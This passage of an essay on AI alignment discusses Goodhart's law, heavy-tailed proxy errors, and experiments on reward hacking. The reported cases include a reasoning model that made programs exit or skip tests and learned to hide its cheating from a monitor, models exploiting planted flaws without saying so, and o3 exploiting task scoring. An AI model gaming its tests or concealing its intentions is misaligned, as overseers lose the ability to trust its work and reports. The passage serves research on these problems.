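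In the other remedy, the person keeps changing the objective. At each step she names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. In the website example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the sensitivity of revenue starts at 1/2 and that of diversity at 1/14. She tells the machine to raise revenue and engagement, watches, and stops it when all four sensitivities are equal, which is when total utility reaches its maximum of 20. The machine must move slowly compared with how often she checks on it, and it mustn't waste resources. If it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, her safest choice would be to switch it off at once. If the machine meets both conditions and doesn't resist correction, Grace's hope for correction holds.

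### Measures that fail at the extremes

A machine can also go wrong when its objective includes everything that matters but measures it imperfectly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. Writers on AI use "Goodhart's law" for any case in which optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen.

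The form of Goodhart's law most relevant to fragility is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at the extremes. Garrabrant's example is height and skill at basketball. Taller people are generally better at it, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a glandular disorder and needed braces to walk. Carlsmith gives the informal argument for expecting the same with values. Two utility functions may agree on every outcome people have compared, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space. If the functions are unrelated in that larger space, the outcome that scores highest on one is no better on the other than an outcome picked at random. He doesn't think this proves that an objective has to be exactly right, because somebody still has to explain when and why the relationship breaks down.

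The harm from an imperfect measure depends partly on how large its errors can get. Suppose each option has a true value V and an unrelated error E, and the machine picks the option with the highest V + E. Let V follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If E follows the same curve, on average half of any high score is true value. With ten options, the machine's choice has an average true value of about 1.1, compared with 1.5 under a perfect measure. With a million options, the average is 3.4 instead of 4.9. The error removes about 29% of the possible value in both cases, but searching more options still leads to a better choice on average.

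The result is very different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds e is 1/e² for any e above 1. Among a million options, the largest error is typically around 1,000 and the next around 700, while the true values all lie between about −5 and 5. The machine then picks whichever option has the largest error, and its true value is on average close to 0, no better than a random choice. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked out conditions for this in 2023. They later showed, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, that penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common safeguard in training, need not prevent it.

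True values can also have heavy tails. If V and E have equally heavy tails, an extremely high score usually comes from only one of them, and each is equally likely, so the machine has about an even chance of finding something extraordinarily good. This matters for scalable values if a few uses of resources really are far better than the rest. Someone with such a value can tolerate larger errors than someone whose best future is only slightly better than an ordinary one, but she can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects true value or error.

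### Language models and their scores

Optimisers have exploited their objectives in many experiments. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect systematically in language models in 2022. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model for the smaller models' approval. This approval kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of generating many answers and picking the one that scored highest, the large model's rating fitted the formula

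d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimisation had moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β are positive constants. The rating peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger imitators with more training data did better.

By 2025 researchers were finding similar behaviour in the most capable models. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that was learning to write software and received a reward when its code passed a set of tests. During training it found two tricks that worked on many tasks: making the program exit before the tests ran, and raising a signal that caused the tests to be skipped. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught these tricks 95% of the time, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning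 openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built flaws into six training environments so that a model earned a reward for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

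METR, which tests what AI systems can do, looked at how often this happens when nobody has planted a flaw. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a broader set of tasks, o3 did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested the difference might be because the model could see how the research tasks were scored.

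These experiments all concern imperfect measures of a goal. Nobody at OpenAI wanted tests to pass for their own sake, and skipping them got the company nothing it valued. The alien's case would be different even if his machine behaved the same way, because the quantity it pursued at the expense of everything else would be the one he cared about most. So the experiments are evidence that a person with a dominant value will find it hard to give a machine that value rather than something that merely went along with it in training. They don't count against the possibility of having a dominant value.

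### Competence and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of this kind, such as skipped tests and circling boats, are harmless and that the designers can usually fix the objective. But they argue that sufficiently capable machines will tend to cause catastrophes if they pursue a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

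Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing a robot whose controls are set at random with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, while the second might make the world unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between these two. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid. If it does nothing, or acts at random, the grid goes on working roughly as before, because doing serious harm takes great competence.

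To avoid a catastrophe at high levels of capability, they argue, the objective would have to carry an impractically large amount of information about what people want. If a designer describes her preferences in a message of k bits, and the machine builds its objective r̂ from that message alone, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where r* is what she really wants and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the objective carries about her preferences. Ratings from human judges count as a message too, so collecting them doesn't avoid the limit. The alternative that Marklund and colleagues favour is to restrict what the machine can do. They prove that under their conditions the right restriction prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

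Marklund and colleagues start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down. The alien's preferences are too complex to write down as well. But suppose his programmers have a list of 1,024 well-defined things that he might want above all else, and orgasmium is one of them. Ten bits are enough to identify it, and a machine that received only those ten bits would give him almost everything he wants. The danger they describe therefore depends on how much information about a person's preferences a machine needs before it can produce a future she would call good, and the length of the full description doesn't determine that amount.
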